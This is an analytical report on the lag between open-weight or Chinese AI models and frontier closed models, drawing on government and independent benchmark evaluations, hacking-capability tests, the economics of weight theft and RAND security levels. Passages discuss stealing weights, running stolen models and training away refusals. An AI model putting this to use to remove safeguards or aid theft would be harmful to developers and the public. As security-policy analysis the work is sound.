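The result depends heavily on how CAISI weights its tests. CAISI gives each of five subject areas a fifth of the weight and splits it equally among the benchmarks in that area. It tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, including only one in hacking and one in abstract reasoning. If the weights apply to those nine, these two tests make up 40% of the model's score, and a private programming test called PortBench adds another 10%. DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on each of the three, and by much less on the other six. The hacking score is also partly an estimate, since CAISI ran only some of the tasks and filled in the rest with its statistical model.

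Counting all nine benchmarks equally would have the opposite problem, because a third of the total would come from tests that barely distinguish strong models. These are high-school maths competitions on which both models score at least 96%.

The gap also varies by skill, which a single number doesn't show. DeepSeek V4 nearly equals GPT-5.5 in maths, but on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it solved 46% of the puzzles while GPT-5.5 solved 79%. CAISI says it chose this version of the method because it is simple and predicts results well, and it also publishes the separate scores.

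CAISI is an American government body, so readers may suspect it of picking tests that suit American models. CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, but that doesn't make the list representative, and outsiders can't check PortBench while its tasks are private. Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain the gap, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a public science test.

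CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, found Zhipu's June model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The lag seemed to have shrunk by two months since DeepSeek V4, but much of this apparent progress probably came from the change of tests. On seven of the eight benchmarks used for both Chinese models, their scores were within about two percentage points of each other, and GLM-5.2 was noticeably better only at hacking. Its results include no test of abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek's model had done badly.

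### Estimates from other tests

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the gap using a version of Epoch's index built from hacking tests. The best open-weight model on it, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. The Decoder reports that a similar study of hacking tasks by Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months.

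Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, measured the lag separately on 18 benchmarks and averaged the results. Another comparison covers 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. For each benchmark, it records when a closed model first passed a score of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, and how much later an open model did.

| Published | Source | Subject | Method | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | Average on Epoch's index | 3 |
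| May 2026 | CAISI | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Item response model | 8 |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General | Average on Epoch's index | 4 |
| 2026 | Comparison of 17 benchmarks | General | Time to pass each score | 8 to 10 on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General | Artificial Analysis index | 2 to 3.5 |
| June 2026 | Dborin | General | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 |
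| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Item response model | 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | Closest earlier closed model | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | Trend in METR's data | 4.4 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | One benchmark | 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | Hacking version of Epoch's index | 6 to 7 |
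| December 2026 | Raschka | General | Artificial Analysis index | 2 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, 3 a month later |
| December 2026 | AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Closest earlier closed model | About 5, counted to the release of the weights |

### Public and held-out tests

Developers' own comparisons tend to give the shortest lags. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7, which was also two months old, and Opus 4.8. The next table shows how far behind the frontier different testers found these two models.

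| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro (months) | GLM-5.2 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own comparison | 2 | 2 or less |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Single hacking tasks, from AISI | 5 | 4 |
| Attack on a simulated network, from AISI | More than 7 | Just under 7 |
| Overall, from CAISI | 8 | 6 |

Developers choose which benchmarks to report. Questions from public benchmarks may get into the training data by accident, and Cloutier and colleagues point out that a company can also build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test. Both are less likely with a held-out benchmark, whose questions aren't public.

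CAISI used one public and one private programming test. On the public one, SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 scored 74%, Opus 4.6 scored 79% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On the private one, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, the scores were 44%, 60% and 78%. DeepSeek V4 was therefore 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 behind on the private one. Preparation for the public test may explain some of the difference between these gaps. But rewriting a whole program is also a bigger job than fixing one bug, so PortBench might have separated the models more even if it were public.

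The comparison of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern across many more tests, but it may overstate the lag on private ones. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the private maths tests, and closed models have received some of the ARC-AGI puzzles through their APIs. Either could have raised the closed models' scores. Some testers also run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions from the developers, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Still, the researchers suspect that the lag is longer on real work than on any of their tests. Developers train on the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks, and the big closed companies learn more about other tasks from their paying customers.

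Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Zhipu's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known security flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That would mean no lag at all, compared with the six to seven months that Barry found. If Zhipu tested the American models with their safeguards on, refusals may have lowered their scores. AISI and CAISI avoid this by testing with the main safeguards off.

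### Kimi K3 and the hardest tasks

By general measures, Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in July 2026. Raschka estimates that it was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Cloutier and colleagues found that it beat Claude Fable 5 on their own mix of agent tests, although they preferred Fable for their daily work.

K3 did much worse on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model gets the fix for each flaw and earns credit for up to 16 achievements as it builds an attack. Early achievements include reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, later ones include reading and writing memory at will, and the last is running any code the attacker likes. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 earned 32% of the credit but never reached the last achievement, which the best American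 models reached on an average of 20 flaws.

An average score can therefore understate the gap between two models for someone who needs a complete attack. K3 did well enough on the early stages to beat GLM-5.2, which earned 24%. But GPT-5.5, from April, had earned 41% in CAISI's slightly earlier tests. So K3 trailed a model nearly three months older, and the leaders had since moved well beyond that model's level.

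K3 did better in the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It got only about halfway on average, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. If attempts are independent, ten attempts at K3's success rate give a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulated network has no defenders, though, and defenders on a real network might notice the failed attempts.

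UK AISI and CAISI warn that they estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for other models. A lag in months calculated from this estimate would be very rough.

Open-weight models seem to be generally weak at long tasks. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older at every level of difficulty. On the network attack, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because the model loses track of a long plan.

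Performance on such tasks depends heavily on how much text a model may write. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of hacking tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work, according to The Decoder. The task length the best models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, so the extra tokens were equivalent to about ten months of progress, more than the lag between open and closed models.

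Testers usually give every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker's budget is in money. AISI calculates that, at the developers' list prices, a network attack using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and on this attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time.

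Moonshot largely fixed this weakness within three months, when K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in a test on networks with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, however.

### Release dates and completion dates

Nearly all these lags are measured from one public release to another, so they depend on which release date is used. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro to its customers in October, four months after Mythos 5, but didn't publish the weights until November. Its lag is four months to the customer release and five to the release of the weights.

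Closed models also exist for some time before their release. Cloutier and colleagues assume, for illustration, that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo matched Fable 5 on Raschka's chart 175 days after Fable 5's release. Counting from that assumed date in February, Ergo was 289 days behind, or nine and a half months.

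That comparison is unfair to Amazon, which must also have finished Ergo some time before releasing it. If both companies waited equally long, the lag between completion dates would still be 175 days. But a thief could take a model's weights as soon as they exist, so the longer figure is closer to the time theft would save. Models that a company never releases don't appear in the charts.

### Is the lag changing?

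Some measurements show open-weight models falling further behind. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, note that the gap widens over time on CAISI's May chart. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four.

Other estimates show rivals catching up. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the lag fell from almost 10 months in December 2024 to 2–3.5 months.

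Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models take to match an era's first closed model halves from one era to the next. Open models took eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the agent era. But open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. Three eras are also very little evidence for a trend, especially since the researchers chose the boundaries afterwards.

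Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. In December 2024, yaroslavvb measured DeepSeek V3 as 9.8 months behind the frontier. Raschka put R1, released a month later, only 130 days (about four months) behind. A chart that begins with V3 therefore shows the lag falling steeply, while one that begins with R1 shows little change or a rise.

Dborin showed in June 2026 that a trend line can give a misleading forecast of rivals' lag behind the frontier. On the main Artificial Analysis index, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted that forecast because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index from the same company.

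Rivals' lag behind the frontier has probably stayed roughly steady since early 2025, at around three to five months on public general tests and longer on private or difficult ones. In hacking, the lag seems to have shortened in the first half of 2026 and then stopped shrinking. AISI says the gap has "broadly held" since July.

Even if the lag stays steady, the models anyone can download keep getting more capable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox fixes supports this finding. GLM-5.3 doesn't have to match Mythos Preview overall to do this. If Barry's lag is counted back from August, when Zhipu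 announced GLM-5.3, the model was level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

### Open-weight, Chinese and rival closed models

Some American companies publish open-weight models and some Chinese models are closed, but people often treat "open-weight" and "Chinese" as the same group because Chinese companies have published most of the best open-weight models. On 3 December, Raschka found the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the lag for models anyone can download would roughly double on this measure, but the companies would be no further behind.

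The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare four models from spring 2026. Each lag runs from the release of an earlier closed model that scored at least as high.

| Model | Released | Score | Earlier closed model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, closed | 16 April | 156.2 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 2 |
| Meta's Muse Spark, closed | 8 April | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 |
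| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, open-weight | 20 April | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, closed | 31 March | 149.1 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 |

The exact lags are unreliable, for the reasons the Qwen 3.6 Max example showed, and individual models may differ from Epoch's four-month average. But the two American models were clearly closer to the frontier than the two Chinese ones. The leading American companies often have no measurable lag behind one another. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 both came out on 5 February 2026, with scores less than a point apart.

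Alibaba's closed model was further behind the frontier than Moonshot's open one, so a closed Chinese model isn't necessarily better than an open one.

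## How much lead the secrecy of weights preserves

A lag of four months doesn't mean that keeping the weights secret gains four months. A thief needs time too, to break in, copy the file and get the model running. Suppose that, counting from the day a developer finishes training a model, a rival would match it in R months without the weights, but could steal the weights and have them working in S months. Then

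Lead preserved = R − S, or 0 if S is larger than R

If a rival would need six months to build a matching model itself and two months to steal the weights, keeping the weights secret delays the rival by four months. If stealing them would take eight months, secrecy preserves no lead, because the rival would have its own model first.

Security may delay a theft without preventing it. In the same example, delaying the theft from month two to month five preserves three months of lead. Delaying it to month twenty preserves only four, because the rival matches the model in month six anyway.

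### Three kinds of rival

The R values in the table come from measured lags, but the S values are assumptions. The range in the last column runs from the shortest R minus the longest S to the longest R minus the shortest S.

| Rival | How it would match the model without theft | R (months) | S, assumed (months) | Lead preserved (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded state lab | Train its own model | 4 to 8 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 7 |
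| Small company | Download an open-weight model | 3 to 10 | 1 to 4 | 0 to 9 |
| Criminal group | Download a model that is good at hacking | 4 to 7 | 2 to 12 | 0 to 5 |

For the state lab, R ranges from four months, the time Moonshot took to match Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks, to eight months, the figure CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The lab already has chips and engineers, so most of S is the time it takes to break in. If R is six months and S is two, secrecy preserves about four months of lead over the lab.

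The secrecy of weights probably makes little difference to most of what a small company wants to do. The company can usually buy access to a closed model on the day of release. It has to wait until somebody publishes a model only if it wants a copy that it controls. It also couldn't openly sell a service built on stolen weights.

A criminal group probably couldn't break into a leading developer, so it would depend on someone else leaking or selling the weights. A government that stole the weights for its own use would have good reason not to share them, in which case the criminals would still have to wait for an open-weight model. But if the thief posted the weights online, S might be only a few weeks for every group that could rent enough chips.

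These values of R measure the time between public releases, but a thief could take the weights as soon as training ends. If a developer holds a finished model for three months before releasing it, secrecy delays people waiting to download an equivalent model by three months more than the table suggests. The correction is smaller for a state lab, because it can also use its own model before announcing it.

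The gain recurs with every new model but does not accumulate. Suppose the developer finishes a better model every three months, R is six months and S is two. With secrecy, the rival matches each model six months after the developer finishes it. A thief with lasting access to the developer's network gets each model after two months, and so stays four months closer to the developer for as long as the access lasts. A thief who gets in only once benefits from month two until month six, when its own research would have produced an equal model.

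### Why the measured lags don't settle it

The observed lags are estimates of R, because they arose while most of the leading weights stayed secret and already include whatever rivals gained from distillation, published research and cheaper training. They don't measure S, which is how close rivals would be if they could copy each new model. A four-month lag therefore doesn't show that secrecy is worth four months, nor does it support Muffett's conclusion that secrecy is worth nothing.

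R also depends on how well the other defences work. If better protection against distillation lengthened R from five months to seven, and S stayed at two, weight secrecy would preserve five months of lead instead of three. Rivals therefore have more to gain from stealing weights when an easier route is closed to them.

Knowing when developers finished training each model would help separate these effects, but they rarely publish those dates. Researchers could also compare a company that lost access to American models with a similar one that kept it, or check whether rivals take longer to match models that were held back, since nobody could distil those before release.

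The best evidence for S would be investigations of real thefts, with dates for the break-in, the copying and the first use. Open-weight releases could at least show how long outsiders take to get a large model running, though thieves might take longer because they may get less help. Moonshot, for example, published software for running Kimi K3 along with its weights, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

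### What only a thief gets

A thief gets the exact model, including skills that rivals may find hard to distil. One such skill could be turning a known flaw into full control of a program. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the best closed models did this for about half of the 41 Chrome flaws, and Kimi K3 did it for none. If The Decoder is right about the cause, Moonshot couldn't distil the skill because Claude refuses such requests, but someone with Claude's weights could have trained away the refusals.

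The thief can also calculate the model's probability for every token and read its full reasoning, both of which providers of closed models now mostly hide. This access allows on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student wrote. A thief who found the stolen model too expensive to run could use it to train a smaller one, without facing account bans or request limits.

Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids the cost of the research behind it, including the experiments, which use much more of a developer's compute than final training runs do. A rival that replicates the model has to repeat some of that work.

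Theft may be most valuable before the developer releases the model. On 23 September, METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 only about three weeks earlier. METR published a summary of its observations on 9 November. A thief who copied the newer model on 23 September would have had it for nearly seven weeks by then, while distillers were still working with older models.

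Unreleased models therefore tend to have a longer R than released ones, since rivals can't distil them and may not know what they can do.

### What limits a thief

Running a stolen model as large as Kimi K3 would take a lot of hardware, though a thief could rent it. Anthropic charged selected customers $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. At that price, a job needing ten million output tokens would cost $1,250, which many criminal groups could afford. The thief's cost might be lower, because the price includes Anthropic's profit, or higher, because rented chips cost the same when idle.

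A state that stole a model's weights but had few chips would get only a small part of the benefit that the owner gets from using the model for large-scale research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do.

The thief also needs software to spread the model across many chips and let it use tools. In a passage quoted at Interconnects, Lambert said that today's models "entail far more than just weights" and that Mythos very likely had innovations of its own in this area. Good engineers could rebuild such software, but the work would add to S. A thief with only the weights would also lack most of the know-how for training the next model.

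A stolen model also falls behind as newer models improve. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI models can handle was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 AISI shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model that was the best available when stolen could, six months later, handle tasks only 2^(−6/4.7), or 41%, as long as the newest model could. With a doubling time of eight months, the figure would be 59%.

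How much this matters depends on the thief's aims. A company selling the stolen model's answers would soon lose customers to better models. But a criminal who can use the model to break into a hospital's old computers can keep doing so until the hospital fixes them.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic wanted them to fix flaws in their software before this model or a similar one became widely available.

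A source told Axios that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). GPT-5.5 came out later that month and completed the same 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

People disagreed about whether this counted as a match, partly because they were discussing different versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was very close to an early version, but that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better at exploiting flaws. Many of the first benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models. Epoch put the April version about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). So GPT-5.5 was perhaps four months of ordinary progress behind the April version, even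 though it came out within weeks of it.

By July, four publicly released closed models had completed the network attack, and the best of them did so at least as reliably as the stronger Mythos Preview. Some of those models may have been Anthropic's, so this doesn't show when another company fully caught up.

The table lists the models that came closest to matching Mythos Preview. For open-weight models, the months are counted up to the date people could download the weights, except for GLM-5.3, whose figure comes from Anthropic's researchers.

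| Model | Months after 7 April | What it could do | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, closed | Under 1 | Complete the network attack in three of ten attempts | Much weaker at exploiting flaws |
| Kimi K3, open-weight | Nearly 4 | Complete the network attack in one of ten attempts | Full control through any of the 41 Chrome flaws |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight | About 5 | Build complete cyberattacks on its own | Overall hacking score was level with closed models from before Mythos Preview |
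| Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight | 7 | Match Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks | Success on AISI's hardest network |

Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so K3.1 Pro had presumably matched Mythos Preview at attacking networks by November. It may not have matched Mythos Preview at exploiting browser flaws, which is a different skill.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, few people could be confident that an open-weight model would get this far so soon. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* judged that the best open-weight models of the time couldn't work as reliably as closed ones across varied agent tasks. In July, AISI warned that its measured lag of four to seven months didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat April's jump. They did repeat it for network attacks, with a lag at the upper end of that range.

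One reason may be that Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. Its hacking skills came from training it to write code, reason and work on its own, and most of Anthropic's rivals were training their models to do the same. From June, rivals could also send requests to the related Claude Fable 5, although its safeguards blocked some hacking work.

Anthropic had been testing Mythos Preview for about a month before the announcement. R was therefore about eight months for a group that wanted to attack networks and had to wait for a model it could download. If S was two months, secrecy would have preserved about six months of lead over that group. Against OpenAI, secrecy preserved almost no lead on the network test and perhaps a few months at exploiting flaws.

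Defenders seem to have used the time. Epoch found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so some of the increase may come from more spending rather than a better model. The security startup AISLE says that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If attackers mainly needed help finding flaws, downloadable models may already have given them much of that help.

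Mythos Preview is only one case, and an unusual one, because it was so far ahead of the trend that it attracted a lot of study. Anthropic restricted access to the model as well as guarding its weights, and it's impossible to tell from the dates how much each contributed to its lead. A smaller advance might have given Anthropic a much shorter lead.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The discussion so far assumes that a month of lead is worth the same whenever it occurs. But if AI speeds up AI research, a developer can achieve more in each month of lead and use the better model to build the next one even sooner.

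The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before that.

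The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

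METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause of the current acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a thief who took only the weights wouldn't get either.

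Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than double the research effort, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Progress comes from better methods as well as more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally:

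Rate of new discoveries ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Since good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by a factor of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a factor of twelve.

By the same formula, a rival that stole such a model and used it to multiply its research labour by ten would make discoveries about 3.2 (√10) times as fast. If it had only enough chips to multiply its labour by four, it would make them twice as fast, or slower than that if it had to take those chips from its experiments. For a rival with plenty of chips, then, a few months with a stolen research model could be worth much more than a few months with a stolen chatbot.

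One objection is that rivals get faster too. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* describes a scenario in which OpenAI uses each version of GPT to train the next, up to GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Commenters replied that companies would more likely use their best models internally and release weaker ones, though someone might still steal the weights.

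The next table starts with a rival four months behind and shows the position a year later. It measures progress in months of work at the old pace.

| What happens | Leader's progress in the year | Rival's progress in the year | Rival's lag in calendar months | Gap in months of old progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Both double their pace | 24 | 24 | 2 | 4 |
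| Only the leader doubles its pace | 24 | 12 | 8 | 16 |

If the leader and the rival both double their pace, the rival's lag falls to two months, but its model is as far behind in capability as before. If only the leader doubles its pace, the original lag doubles and the capability gap quadruples.

Rivals' measured lags have stayed roughly steady since early 2025. If the frontier has sped up, a steady lag means that rivals have also sped up, after a delay, and that each month of lag now represents a larger difference in capability. Epoch's benchmark data shows only slight evidence of this, a one-point rise in the average gap between open-weight and closed models, but it leaves out unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, and that the acceleration is clearer when internal models are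 included.

It is unclear how long this could continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but said that AI on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) describes how a temporary lead could become permanent if better AI brings in more money, which pays for still better AI. Buck is unsure whether outsiders would take more or less time to learn the leading companies' methods during a rapid acceleration.

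Epoch AI expects richer companies to benefit more because they can run more copies of their best models on research. A rival with far fewer chips would therefore fall behind even if its models were equally good. Theft would help that rival most if the leading companies stopped selling access to the models they use for research, because it could then no longer use or distil them without stealing them.

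## Where security effort should go

A developer that wants to keep its lead has limited money and staff time to divide among the routes by which capabilities spread, and strict security also slows research. The table compares five places to put the effort. Only governments control chip exports, but both governments and developers have a role in preparing for when anyone can download an equivalent model.

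| Effort | Route it closes | How long it helps | Against whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Theft of a finished model | Until rivals match the model anyway, often 3 to 10 months | States, companies and anyone to whom a thief might leak | Low for basic measures, but special buildings and slower research at the top |
| Guarding the API | Distillation of released models | Perhaps weeks to months | Companies that train their own models | Lost sales and wrongly blocked customers |
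| Protecting secrets and staff | Leaks of training methods | Weeks to years | Rivals with chips and engineers | Less sharing among researchers, and limits on their private lives |
| Controlling chips | Large training runs, and large-scale use of any model | As long as the controls hold | States and companies, but hardly criminals | Lost chip sales and diplomatic friction |
| Preparing for wide availability | None, but it reduces the harm after a capability spreads | For as long as defenders keep up | Everyone, including criminals | Finding flaws, fixing them and updating old systems |

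### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from a 2024 RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections |
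|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, login with a second factor |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
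| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A standard operation is one that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year. Top-priority operations are the handful for which it develops special tools and accepts high costs.

Limits on outgoing data work because weights are so large. If a connection lets out 10 gigabytes a day, copying a 1.4-terabyte model such as Kimi K3 takes 140 days. But RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Heavy API traffic is probably part of the difficulty. A service that writes 100 billion tokens a day sends out about 400 gigabytes of text, so a limit high enough for its customers could let the whole model out in four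 days.

The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels, which consist of ordinary good practice, and disagreed more about each level above them. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. A few believed SL3 would be enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, in which case SL5 would be expensive and still fail.

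### Progress towards SL5

Developers publish few details of their security. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. It said the controls were aimed chiefly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, which is roughly the level of threat SL3 covers.

RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) attributes this to companies' inability to run their own counterintelligence services to detect foreign infiltrators, and to their having little commercial reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits the public. It suggests that governments share the cost or guarantee to buy from secure facilities. In the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward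 Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people who wanted to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, by about May 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports that it has since grown to more than 50 participants, including data-centre operators and chip suppliers. The first version of its standard concentrates on what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware.

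Official standards are at an earlier stage. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists July talks on the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI. NIST then published a draft analysis of AI data-centre security with basic recommendations, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Existing standards don't fit AI data centres well. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that ordinary monitoring may not cope with the volume of data AI chips exchange, and that shutting machines down to contain an intruder wastes expensive computing time.

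Even if the task force meets its target, SL5 will come too late to protect any model released in 2026, because rivals will have matched those models by then. A developer that starts building SL5 security now would be protecting its models of 2028 and later.

### Weights or research secrets first?

People who want to prioritize protecting weights argue that a thief gets the whole model and keeps the copy even after the developer discovers the break-in.

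A developer may spend years building strong security for models that rivals match in months. Supporters of that effort can reply that the same security protects each new model, which is a good answer if the developer stays ahead. RAND left models whose weights aren't critical to secure out of its recommendations, and noted that securing particular copies is pointless once a model is public.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that protecting research secrets was more urgent than protecting weights. Aschenbrenner thought weights would become critical once models could do AI research themselves, but that researchers were already working out how to build such models. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to leak the most important of these methods to China within one or two years unless they improved their security.

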